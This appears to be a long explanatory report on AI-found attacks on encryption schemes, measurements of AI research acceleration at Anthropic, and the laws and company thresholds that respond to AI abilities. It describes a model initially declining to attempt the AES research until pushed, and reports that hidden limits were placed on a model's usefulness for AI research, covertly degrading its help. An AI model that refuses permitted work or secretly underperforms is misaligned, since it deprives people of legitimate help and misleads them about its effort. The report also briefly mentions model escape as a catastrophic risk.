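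A completely random table would make the system slow and its keys large, so the two standards build the table from blocks of 256 × 256 numbers. In each block, 256 numbers determine the rest. Cryptographers call the result a structured lattice. The pattern may give an attacker something to exploit, and some experts distrusted such patterns before AI models studied them. The cr.yp.to blog (2026) argued in June that nobody should rely on ideal lattices, an even more structured type.

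### The attacks on HAWK and AES

The first notable AI results came in July. HAWK was a lattice-based signature scheme that NIST was considering as an additional standard, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview found a much better attack in about 60 hours, for roughly $100,000. The attack uses a hidden symmetry of HAWK's lattice, which is a way of mapping the lattice onto itself. Researchers already knew that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but not whether anyone could find one in HAWK. One of the model's agents judged the approach infeasible before another made it work.

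HAWK-256 is a small version of HAWK that the designers offered as a challenge. The expected number of steps needed to break it fell from 2^64 to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million, and the published code shows the attack working. The versions intended for use are HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 (The Hacker News, 2026). They remain impractical to attack, but would need keys twice as long to be as secure as intended. According to Wetmore's *Claude Mythos Found a Flaw in HAWK* (2026), that would remove much of HAWK's appeal, and the designers withdrew it.

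The other July result concerns the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which encrypts data once both sides share a key. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often study versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin remains. Mythos Preview made the best known attack on the seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. But the attack still requires the target to encrypt about 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker, which would take more than a quadrillion years at a billion messages a second.

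People supplied little of the technical content. The person who supervised the HAWK work had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice specialist. In the AES project, the model at first declined to look for an improvement because it considered one impossible. A researcher then sent it a few short messages insisting on original work. If the researcher had accepted the first answer, the company would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked this ability.

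Checking the results took much more human effort. Anthropic could test the HAWK attack by running it, but two researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in the AES attack, which no computer can carry out in full. Codebreaking is therefore as easy to check as software hacking only when a computer can run the attack in full.

### A faster attack that is slower in practice

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that unreleased Claude models had found. The main paper presents a quantum algorithm for certain structured-lattice problems, including some versions of learning with errors. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, so it eventually grows much more slowly than an exponential. The result is asymptotic, meaning it describes what happens as the problem grows without limit. A practical attack has to work at the problem sizes people use, on a machine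 that somebody could build.

An invented example shows how far apart the two can be. Suppose that for a problem of size *n*, an old method takes 2^(*n*/4) steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ *n*)³):

| Size *n* | Old method | New method |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2^64 steps | 2^512 steps |
| 4,096 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^1,728 steps |
| 65,536 | 2^16,384 steps | 2^4,096 steps |

The new method is faster only above a size of about 9,100, where both methods need more than 2^2,000 steps, too many for either to be usable. Small changes in such a formula also have huge effects. If the power in the new method were 3.4 instead of 3, the number of steps it needs at size 256 would rise from 2^512 to 2^1,176.

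The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, found the same pattern in the real algorithm. According to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*, the group concluded that even 2^1000 quantum operations would not be nearly enough to break ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the weakest settings of the two standards. For comparison, a billion machines each doing a billion billion operations a second since the universe began would have completed only about 2^148. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) gives the figure as 2^1000 quantum bits, the basic units of a quantum computer's memory, but the group was counting operations.

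The algorithm also gains little from the way ML-KEM and ML-DSA increase their security. Its advantage appears as the blocks get larger, but both standards keep the block size at 256 and use more blocks instead.

Root.cz's *Claude objavil teoretický kvantový útok na mriežkové problémy* reports that Anthropic also published the main claims in Lean. That settles whether the mathematics is correct, but Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When* that a formally verified proof does not establish how much a result matters for security. Someone still has to work out what computing resources the attack would need against a real key.

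The other three papers made cryptographers more confident in unstructured lattices, which lack the repeating pattern. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, the four papers include results on how solving one lattice problem helps to solve another. Such a link can be reassuring, because a scheme is probably hard to break if a fast way to break it would also solve a problem that has resisted everyone for decades. Anthropic also reported finding no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system. This is useful evidence, but its weight depends on how much effort went into the search. CIRG has asked AI companies to publish what they attempted and how much effort they spent.

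### Whether the attack will improve

CIRG expects improvements soon, but their importance depends on whether they reduce the computation needed to break keys of the sizes used in practice. Earlier failures to find a quantum attack are less reassuring than they seem. Schneier (2024) noted in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that researchers had spent decades trying to break lattice systems with ordinary computers but had done much less work on quantum attacks.

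Other mathematical results affect cryptography too. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that certain logic puzzles take exponential time to solve. IT-Administrator reports that researchers have since used this work to build slightly faster attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Experts Urge Firms to Continue PQC Transition Amid Anthropic Rumors* describes a 23 November paper in which AI helped make a future quantum attack on RSA more efficient. That would bring forward the date when a quantum computer could break RSA.

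A scheme can also fail suddenly. In 2022 two researchers broke one of NIST's candidates in an hour on a laptop, according to Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022). That scheme did not use lattices and was used far less than ML-KEM is now, but the case shows that a long record of failed attacks does not guarantee that a scheme will weaken gradually enough to give warning.

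### What the experts advise

Outside cryptographers agree that the lattice attack is not a practical threat. Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT told NPR that it matters only if quantum computers are at least as large as the Earth. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that Britain's NCSC judged the necessary resources to be "far beyond the capabilities of any realistic future computer". One member of CIRG, Vadim Lyubashevsky, works at IBM, which developed the algorithms behind both standards and so has an interest in their reputation. But the group also urged NIST to standardise more systems based on different mathematics, even if they are less efficient, which hardly favours the existing standards.

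CIRG and the NCSC recommend continuing the move to post-quantum encryption. Waiting would prolong the use of RSA and similar systems, which a far smaller quantum computer could break. Attackers can also store encrypted messages now and decrypt them later. CIRG recommends using the highest security setting each application can support, and hybrids that combine two schemes so that an attacker has to break both.

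It also wants organisations to be able to replace one algorithm without rebuilding the whole system. This is hardest for devices with cryptography built into their hardware. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the US National Security Agency (NSA) warning that such devices may need costly replacement.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more worried about the speed of discovery. According to Valsorda (2026), Aaronson earlier in the year compared the situation to 1939 and 1940, when physicists stopped publishing research on nuclear fission. On 25 November he wrote that he was virtually certain that AI companies had major unpublished results in cryptography, and predicted that some would break systems in use. After the lattice papers appeared, he told NPR that cryptography was in a period of "enormous volatility".

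The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), argues that a new codebreaking ability is most useful now, while the world is choosing new algorithms, because it can expose the weak ones before people depend on them. HAWK is a good example. His argument assumes that enough mathematical problems will remain hard, even for AI, to base new algorithms on.

### Undisclosed weaknesses in encryption now in use

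Evidence beyond the lattice papers soon seemed to strengthen Aaronson's warning. On 2 December, US security agencies revealed that AI companies had recently made discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography*, the agencies did not consider these discoveries an immediate and widespread threat.

Three days later, OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that each had independently found mathematical flaws in some cryptography that internet users rely on. These flaws are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies have not named the affected systems or published their methods. They recommend the NIST standards as the remedy, so the flaws are probably in older public-key systems, such as RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography.

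Outsiders cannot judge how serious the findings are. Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, called the discovery new and valid but said there was no immediate danger, according to Head Topics' *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause AI cryptography research*. A Turkish summary of an Axios report, *NSA'nın yapay zeka şirketlerinden şifrelemede geçici durdurma istediği belirtildi*, reports that the companies have not broken existing encryption but think they may be close to doing so with enough computing power. The joint statement does not confirm this.

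More specific claims are rumours. The investor Nic Carter suggested that a laboratory might have found a faster way for ordinary computers to factor numbers or solve the problem behind elliptic-curve cryptography, but nobody has confirmed it. According to another rumour, OpenAI had proved that ordinary computers can efficiently solve everything that quantum computers can, which would include breaking RSA. Mowshowitz reports in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that OpenAI's Mark Chen denied it.

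Progress has clearly been fast. The unit distance proof appeared in May and the HAWK attack in July, and by early December two companies had found weaknesses in encryption that people rely on. It is less clear whether better mathematics alone was responsible, because neither company has disclosed how much it trained its models on cryptography. But the HAWK attack came from finding a symmetry in a lattice, which is ordinary mathematical work, so a model that gets better at such work will probably find more attacks.

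### Sharing dangerous mathematics before publication

The companies released less detail when a finding affected systems in use:

| Finding | Who learned of it first | What the companies published |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK attack | HAWK's designers, academics, the US government and industry partners | A full paper and working code |
| Quantum attack on structured lattices | Outside cryptographers and the US government | Full papers and Lean proofs |
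| Weaknesses in encryption now in use | The US government | Their existence, without the methods or the systems affected |

Telling outside experts about results before publication is a sensible model. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June, a month before publication. It gave its lattice results to several future members of CIRG on 16 November, two weeks before the papers came out. Readers could then compare the company's claims with an independent assessment the day the papers came out.

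The public side of the lattice release went badly. On 29 November Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, posted a link to CIRG's new website without explaining what the group was reviewing. Speculation that AI had broken modern encryption was already spreading. Another person who had been briefed posted a hash of the main paper's title, a digital fingerprint meant to keep the words secret, but somebody worked out the title by the next morning.

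Nadim Kobeissi, a cryptographer with an advance copy, asked why Anthropic had allowed an "uncontrolled fear cycle", according to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026). He had felt obliged to reassure cryptocurrency owners himself. Anthropic could have announced earlier that the papers described a theoretical quantum attack with no effect on systems in use, without revealing how it worked. But even an accurate reassurance about one paper can mislead, as when some readers dismissed the whole episode once the lattice papers proved harmless, then learned of the other weaknesses days later.

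Secrecy also hurts defenders, because an organisation that does not know which algorithm is weak cannot decide which of its systems to replace first. *The Proof They Couldn't Publish*, by extrasmall0, describes a partial solution that Google tried in the spring. The company used a zero-knowledge proof to show that it had a more efficient quantum attack on elliptic curves without revealing the attack. Outsiders can use such a proof to check that a danger is real, but attackers also learn where to look.

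Withholding a method works only until somebody else finds it. AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the NSA asked both companies to suspend their cryptography research. In their joint statement, the companies cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The HAWK attack took 60 hours and cost $100,000, which supports her point by suggesting that others could easily make similar discoveries. A pause could still help if it gave defenders time to replace vulnerable systems. OpenAI and Anthropic plan to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, while the NCSC's timetable allows until 2031 for high-priority systems and 2035 for the rest.

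## What do these gains imply for the pace of AI progress?

AI progress on work that a computer can check is faster than most forecasters expected. By October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its researchers' use of AI probably caused most of the speed-up. The evidence for a similar speed-up on open-ended work is much weaker.

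### Forecasts that were too slow, and some that were too fast

In July, forecasters on the prediction website Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s. A week before Alpöge released his proof, they expected one in about 2035. Mowshowitz points out that many of them rarely update their forecasts, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though still well after 2026. Terence Tao said 35 days before the announcement that the problem needed something beyond current AI, and suggested "maybe 2050". OpenAI's October release had already included a large step towards a proof when he said this.

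Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, gave a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI. Claude did even worse when asked about a proof within a 40-day window, putting the chance at 0.05% and calling anything above 0.5% "badly miscalibrated".

A single surprise is weak evidence that the superforecasters were careless, because events forecast at 10% should happen one time in ten. Claude's answer of 0.05% is much harder to excuse, since events with that forecast should happen only once in 2,000 times.

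An older set of forecasts suggests that superforecasters tend to underestimate AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute collected predictions from 169 superforecasters and subject experts. Its *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that the two groups did about equally well overall on 38 questions. But for the AI advances that happened, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%, according to the institute's figures in Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute*. These averages leave out advances that didn't happen, so they would make any cautious forecaster look too pessimistic.

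Some forecasts were much better. The community forecast on Metaculus' *Will another Millennium Prize Problem be solved before 2028?* is 58%. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, Tao predicted in December 2025 that AI would sweep through thousands of conjectures in the next few years and solve many of them. He was right about the method, but OpenAI's model did something very similar within ten months. In December 2024, Matt Schwartz bet the mathematician Daniel Litt at even odds that the Riemann hypothesis would be proved by the end of 2026, and he won $200.

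Successful predictions can mislead too, because people remember them and forget the failed ones. One person wrote in July that the Riemann hypothesis would fall on 21 November, and Lean's community certified the proof that day. The same post predicted that Gödel's theorem would fall the following February.

Forecasts about practical work have more often predicted faster progress than occurred. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would write 90% of all code within six months. In May 2026 Claude was writing just over 80% of the code merged at Anthropic itself, according to Tom's Hardware. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in January 2025 that AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. By August 2026 the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit had not risen.

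*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025, also looked too fast at first. It predicted that models would score 85% on a leading coding benchmark in mid-2025, but they reached about 75%, as the forum user tdko discusses. By November 2026 the scenario looked too slow. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz judges that AI research was speeding up several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. A forecaster can be wrong in both directions within two years, so extrapolating from the latest miss is risky.

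In March 2025, Litt illustrated the unevenness with a joke about a person who believes that AI will prove the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 but that Apple won't deliver a Siri based on a language model until 2027. Apple did deliver one in time, using Google's model, though Mowshowitz says it is not good.

### How far should the evidence shift our beliefs?

Suppose that one of two hypotheses is true. On the broad hypothesis, AI is progressing rapidly at every kind of intellectual work. On the narrow hypothesis, it is progressing rapidly only where results can be checked cheaply and reliably. Bayes' rule gives the odds of the broad hypothesis after a new piece of evidence:

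new odds = old odds × P(evidence | broad) / P(evidence | narrow)

P(evidence | broad) is the probability of seeing the evidence if the broad hypothesis is true. The probabilities below are illustrative, and the calculation starts with even odds.

| Evidence | Probability if broad | Probability if narrow | New odds | Chance that broad is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 1 | 50% |
| The 2026 proofs | 30% | 20% | 1.5 | 60% |
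| All fifteen businesses lost money | 40% | 80% | 0.75 | 43% |
| Success on freelance projects rose sixfold | 50% | 25% | 1.5 | 60% |

The proofs are only weak evidence for either hypothesis, because both predict rapid progress in mathematics. They slightly favour the broad hypothesis, since finding a proof also takes judgement about what to try. But Alpöge supplied some of that judgement for the Riemann proof, so the likelihood ratio should not be much above 1.

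The business losses count against the broad hypothesis, but new companies often lose money in their first three days whoever runs them. The fifteen businesses also used only three models, under the same rules and in the same 77 hours, so they count as one observation in the table. If they were instead treated as fifteen independent observations, and each had an 80% chance of losing money under the broad hypothesis and a 95% chance under the narrow one, the probability of the broad hypothesis would fall from 60% to about 10%.

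The losses also measure how good the agents are, while the hypotheses concern how fast they are improving, and a weak agent may be improving quickly. The sixfold rise on freelance projects is more relevant because it compares two dates and people judged the work. Understanding AI notes that most benchmarks use easily verified tasks. Both hypotheses predict that scores on those tasks will rise, so these benchmarks are less useful here.

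The proofs should have had a much larger effect on people who expected slow progress everywhere. Suppose someone gave that view a 50% probability and the other two 25% each, and thought the proofs had only a 1% chance of arriving in 2026 if progress was slow everywhere. After the proofs, they should give the slow-progress view about 4%. This explains how the proofs could astonish so many people but do little to settle whether AI will soon be good at office work.

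People can also revise their forecasts too much. After the Riemann proof, a prediction market's probability that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50% within a week. P versus NP is the question of whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check. The jump would be justified only if the Riemann proof were at least 19 times as likely in a world where someone settles P versus NP before 2028 as in one where nobody does. Mowshowitz calls the move an overreaction, although he thinks 5% was too low.

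### Yudkowsky's argument about AI research

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks the Riemann proof is a warning about AI research. He argues that the Riemann hypothesis differs from earlier problems AI solved because, over three decades, people had named it in advance as a sign of dangerously advanced AI. With the earlier results, one could reasonably ask whether AI was solving famous problems that happened to be easy for it. He expects the methods behind the proof to extend to anything testable, including AI research. If better AI speeds up the next round of research, progress could accelerate with little warning.

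People chose the Riemann hypothesis in advance, which answers the objection about easy targets. That choice is weaker evidence of danger, because they may have made it for mistaken reasons. *Understanding AI* recalls a scenario in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which an AI asked to prove the hypothesis turns the solar system into computing equipment. The actual proof took a mathematician and Claude 41 days, so the problem required much less than people had imagined when they made it a symbol.

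The most doubtful step is the claim that improvements to AI can be tested definitively. Only a large and expensive experiment can show whether an idea that works in a small model also works in a large one. Some good ideas look worse than their rivals for a long time. The Dwarkesh Podcast's *Terence Tao* gives the example of Copernicus, whose model of circular orbits around the sun at first made worse predictions than the older theory. A new way of building AI could similarly lose to a method that engineers have spent years refining.

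Even so, computers can check much of the work in AI research. Tom's Hardware describes an Anthropic test in which each new model tries to make some training code faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. Claude also succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This second result is hard to explain under a strict version of the narrow hypothesis, though a vaguely described program can still be easy to test once it is written.

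### How much faster is AI research now?

Researchers have measured the speed-up at three levels, with very different results. At the level of individual tasks, METR (2026) reports two controlled trials with open-source programmers. In the first, in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the later trial, AI cut task time by an estimated 18% for programmers returning from the first trial and 4% for new recruits, but neither result rules out a small slowdown. METR thinks the true gain could be much higher among the programmers and tasks that dropped out of the experiment.

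The second level is a researcher's overall output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, and warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. From the eightfold increase, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) concludes that researchers' output must have more than doubled, provided the new code is as good as the old.

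A simple model shows why eight times as much code yields far less than eight times the research output. If code and everything else a researcher does matter equally, output grows with the square root of the amount of code, so it rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. If half the new code is worthless, the factor falls to √4, or 2. The result depends heavily on how much of the extra code was worth writing, and others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion.

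Staff's own estimates are much higher. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines an earlier claim of a fourfold gain and considers it very unlikely if taken literally, because AI would have to help as much as having every employee do everything four times faster, including thinking and attending meetings. By October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these quick polls as very weak evidence.

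The third level is the progress of the whole company, which matters most for forecasts. METR studied it in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined internal test scores and training data and interviewed about 15 key staff. It estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the earlier rate, but would not be surprised if the true rate was 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

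One of their main pieces of evidence is that Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause this. This addresses Todd's suggestion in the spring, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that Mythos might reflect a one-off jump in training computation.

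Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. If the pace doubled, AI's share of the increase would be 0.8, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. That is a very large effect for tools that still mostly assist people, but it is far below 12 times, so either the staff overestimate their gains or most of the extra productivity does not lead to better models.

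There are good reasons to be cautious about the doubling. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and METR says it may exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* also points out that no measure of AI ability has equal units the way the Celsius scale does. If ten points at the top of an index represent a smaller improvement than ten points lower down, steady progress can look like acceleration.

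Outsiders also cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

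The finding surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. But a controlled experiment would be more convincing than a trend. The Decoder reported in August that METR wants to compare the same researchers working with and without AI, which is hard to organise.

### The limits set by computing power and experiments

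Faster thinking and coding help less if researchers have to wait for experiments. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, including four spent waiting for training runs. If AI makes the other six weeks' work ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, making it 2.2 times as fast. Even if AI did that work instantly, the project would take four weeks and be only 2.5 times as fast. Speeding it up further would require more computing power, or AI that needs fewer or smaller experiments.

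METR looked for limits on AI progress at Anthropic and found no evidence of a major one in the next 12 months, whether in algorithms, computing power or data. It is not confident in this conclusion because its understanding changed several times during the review. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training. Anthropic's researchers saw signs that this could change soon.

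Better mathematics could in principle ease the limit on computing power directly. Most of the arithmetic in training an AI model is matrix multiplication, which combines two grids of numbers into a third. For two grids with *n* rows and *n* columns each, the textbook method needs about *n*³ steps, because it adds up *n* products for each of the *n*² entries in the answer. In 1969 Volker Strassen reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.81, and by 2024 others had lowered it to 2.371.

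OpenAI's October release reduced the exponent for matrix multiplication to 2.25. On 24 November the company published a proof that no exact method can do better (Kasanmascheff, *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*). The proof works by contradiction. It shows that a lower exponent would let a computer check several separate lists for repeated items in fewer steps than mathematicians have proved necessary.

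*OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026) gives OpenAI's exact bound for multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices. Any method needs at least *n*^(9/4)/2 multiplications or divisions, even if additions are not counted. Lean has checked the proof for methods that do not use division. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the true exponent is 2, which is incompatible with OpenAI's bound.

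None of this makes AI faster today. The formulas *n*^2.25 and *n*³ each leave out a constant factor. For grids with 10,000 rows, *n*^2.25 is a thousand times smaller than *n*³, so the textbook method is still faster if the new method's constant is more than a thousand times larger. One commentator in Mowshowitz's collection of reactions to the October release notes that nobody has yet found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Practical gains have been much smaller. In 2025 Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve reduced the number of multiplications needed to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers from 49 to 48, or about 2%.

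The November result limits how much this kind of mathematics can help. But it applies only to exact answers, and AI training tolerates small errors, so faster approximate methods remain possible. Most known ways to make training cheaper, such as better chips and better use of data, do not depend on the exponent.

### What unreleased models do to outside forecasts

Most outsiders judge AI by the models they can use, which may be months behind the best ones. At the time of METR's review, Anthropic had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz says that including new internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. The Riemann proof also came from an unreleased version of Claude, according to Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*.

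A constant delay before release makes outsiders underestimate how good AI is, but not how fast it is improving. If progress is twice as fast as before, a four-month delay hides eight months of progress at the old pace. A growing delay also distorts the trend. Suppose a company progresses at twice the old pace, but its delay grows from two months to five over a year. The public sees only nine months of work over that year, so progress looks 1.5 times as fast as before. When the company shortens the delay again, the public sees a jump that didn't happen inside the company.

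AI companies can also use far more computing power on a single problem than an ordinary user can, so even a forecaster with access to the same model may not see what it can do.

A forecast can be wrong from the start if the result already exists but is secret. Alpöge and Claude had a proof of the general form of the Riemann hypothesis by 16 November, so anyone who spent the next four days predicting when it would be proved was predicting something that had already happened. Claude made a related mistake when it gave its 0.05% forecast. It later recognised that being asked such a specific question should have made it consider that a proof might already exist.

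Forecasters can reduce these errors by using the date a company finished training a model instead of its release date. Independent reviews like METR's provide some of this information, but they cover one company at a time. Even a company's own publications can lag; METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

### What would prove each hypothesis wrong?

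The broad hypothesis would be wrong if office work stopped improving while mathematics and programming continued to advance quickly. Andon Labs could test this by repeating its 77-hour trial a year from now with the same rules and budgets. If the agents still turned clicks into sales at well below the human rate, that would be evidence against rapid progress everywhere. The July accounting tasks are a cleaner test because the early models' results are on record. If the best models at the end of 2027 still rarely got a task right in all eight attempts, that would be very hard to reconcile with the broad hypothesis.

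The narrow hypothesis would be wrong if AI improved rapidly at work that nobody had made checkable. Success on office tasks would fit both hypotheses if developers had trained models on those tasks using experts' criteria. A better test would use work that models hadn't been trained on in this way. For example, an AI could run a shop for a year while a human manager ran a similar one. In research, experts could rate projects proposed by AI and by people without knowing which were which. They could then fund a random selection of the projects to see which produced useful results.

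Both hypotheses predict continued progress on checkable work, so a long stall in mathematics and programming would undermine both. Even if one of them is correct, AI research may not keep accelerating. A second METR review in October 2027 could help settle whether it will. If Anthropic's pace were still about twice the old rate despite much better models, something other than the models' ability would probably be holding research back. If it had reached four times the old rate without faster growth in computing power, Yudkowsky's fear that AI progress feeds on itself would have much stronger support.

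## What do current laws and company rules respond to?

Most current rules respond either to how much computation a developer uses to train a model or to a dangerous ability in the finished model. In 2026, hacking prompted more government action than any other ability. Mathematical results led the US government to issue advice about encryption, but none of the main laws or company thresholds takes effect when a model proves a theorem or becomes good at bookkeeping.

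### Training computation as a trigger

A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations that go into training a model. For most language models, a good approximation is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations, the threshold in the European Union's AI Act. California and New York set theirs ten times higher. If a chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, 30,000 chips would pass the EU threshold in just under ten days and the state threshold in about 96. A developer can calculate this before training starts, so it knows early which laws will apply.

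| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training operations | more than 10^25 | more than 10^26 | more than 10^26 |
| Revenue condition | none | above $500 million a year for the fullest duties | above $500 million a year |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | "without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
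| Status | duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 | in force since January 2026 | due to take effect in January 2027 |

In the EU, a model that passes the computation threshold counts as having "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It then has to evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any serious risks it finds and protect the model from theft. The Commission can also place a model below the threshold in this category, based on factors such as its test results and number of users.

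California requires every developer above its threshold to publish a report when it releases a new frontier model. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must also publish a framework that explains how it tests for and responds to catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a risk that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from specific causes, such as help with making weapons, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that escapes its developer's control.

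Under California's law, computation and revenue determine which companies must have a framework. Each company then decides in its framework which abilities call for action and how capable a model must be before it needs stronger safeguards. New York's law works in much the same way, after amendments that brought it close to California's.

A federal law could override the state rules. In June, the law firm Pillsbury (2026) described a bipartisan draft bill that would create a federal framework and temporarily block some state AI laws.

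### The companies' own thresholds

The three leading developers each publish a policy that names dangerous abilities and the safeguards those abilities require. The table paraphrases each policy's thresholds and gives the date of each version.

| Policy | Hacking | Biology | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | no formal threshold | helps to make known chemical or biological weapons, with a higher threshold for new kinds | could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, top-tier research teams |
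| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025), "High" level | automates attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or finds and exploits useful flaws by itself | gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat | helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | helps enough with major attacks to add severe harm | helps people with low or moderate resources enough to add severe harm | has sped up AI progress well beyond its historical rate |

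OpenAI also has a "Critical" level. A model reaches it in hacking if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In AI research, a model can reach it by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeping up that pace for several months. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, while one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

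Each company decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold. Outside testers may supply evidence, but they don't take part in the decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, leadership decides, and a board committee can overrule the decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Google DeepMind relies on internal safety and governance councils.

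These decisions take a lot of judgement, because phrases such as "meaningful help" have no exact measure. The laboratory trial with 153 novices took eight weeks to test one form of help, and its result was still uncertain. Companies therefore often act before they have proof. As a precaution, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology in July 2025 and GPT-5.3-Codex as High in hacking in February 2026.

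Companies also act outside their formal thresholds. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of its hacking skill, although the company's policy had no threshold for hacking. In June 2026, Anthropic put hidden limits on Claude Fable 5's usefulness for AI research. It backed down after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage" (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*). Users can see a refusal, but they may not notice when a model deliberately gives them worse help.

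### A secret federal threshold for hacking

An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 created a process for setting the US government's own hacking threshold. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

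A developer can ask the government whether an unfinished model qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with the officials to choose those partners. These steps are voluntary, and the order states that its section on frontier models does not authorise a mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI models.

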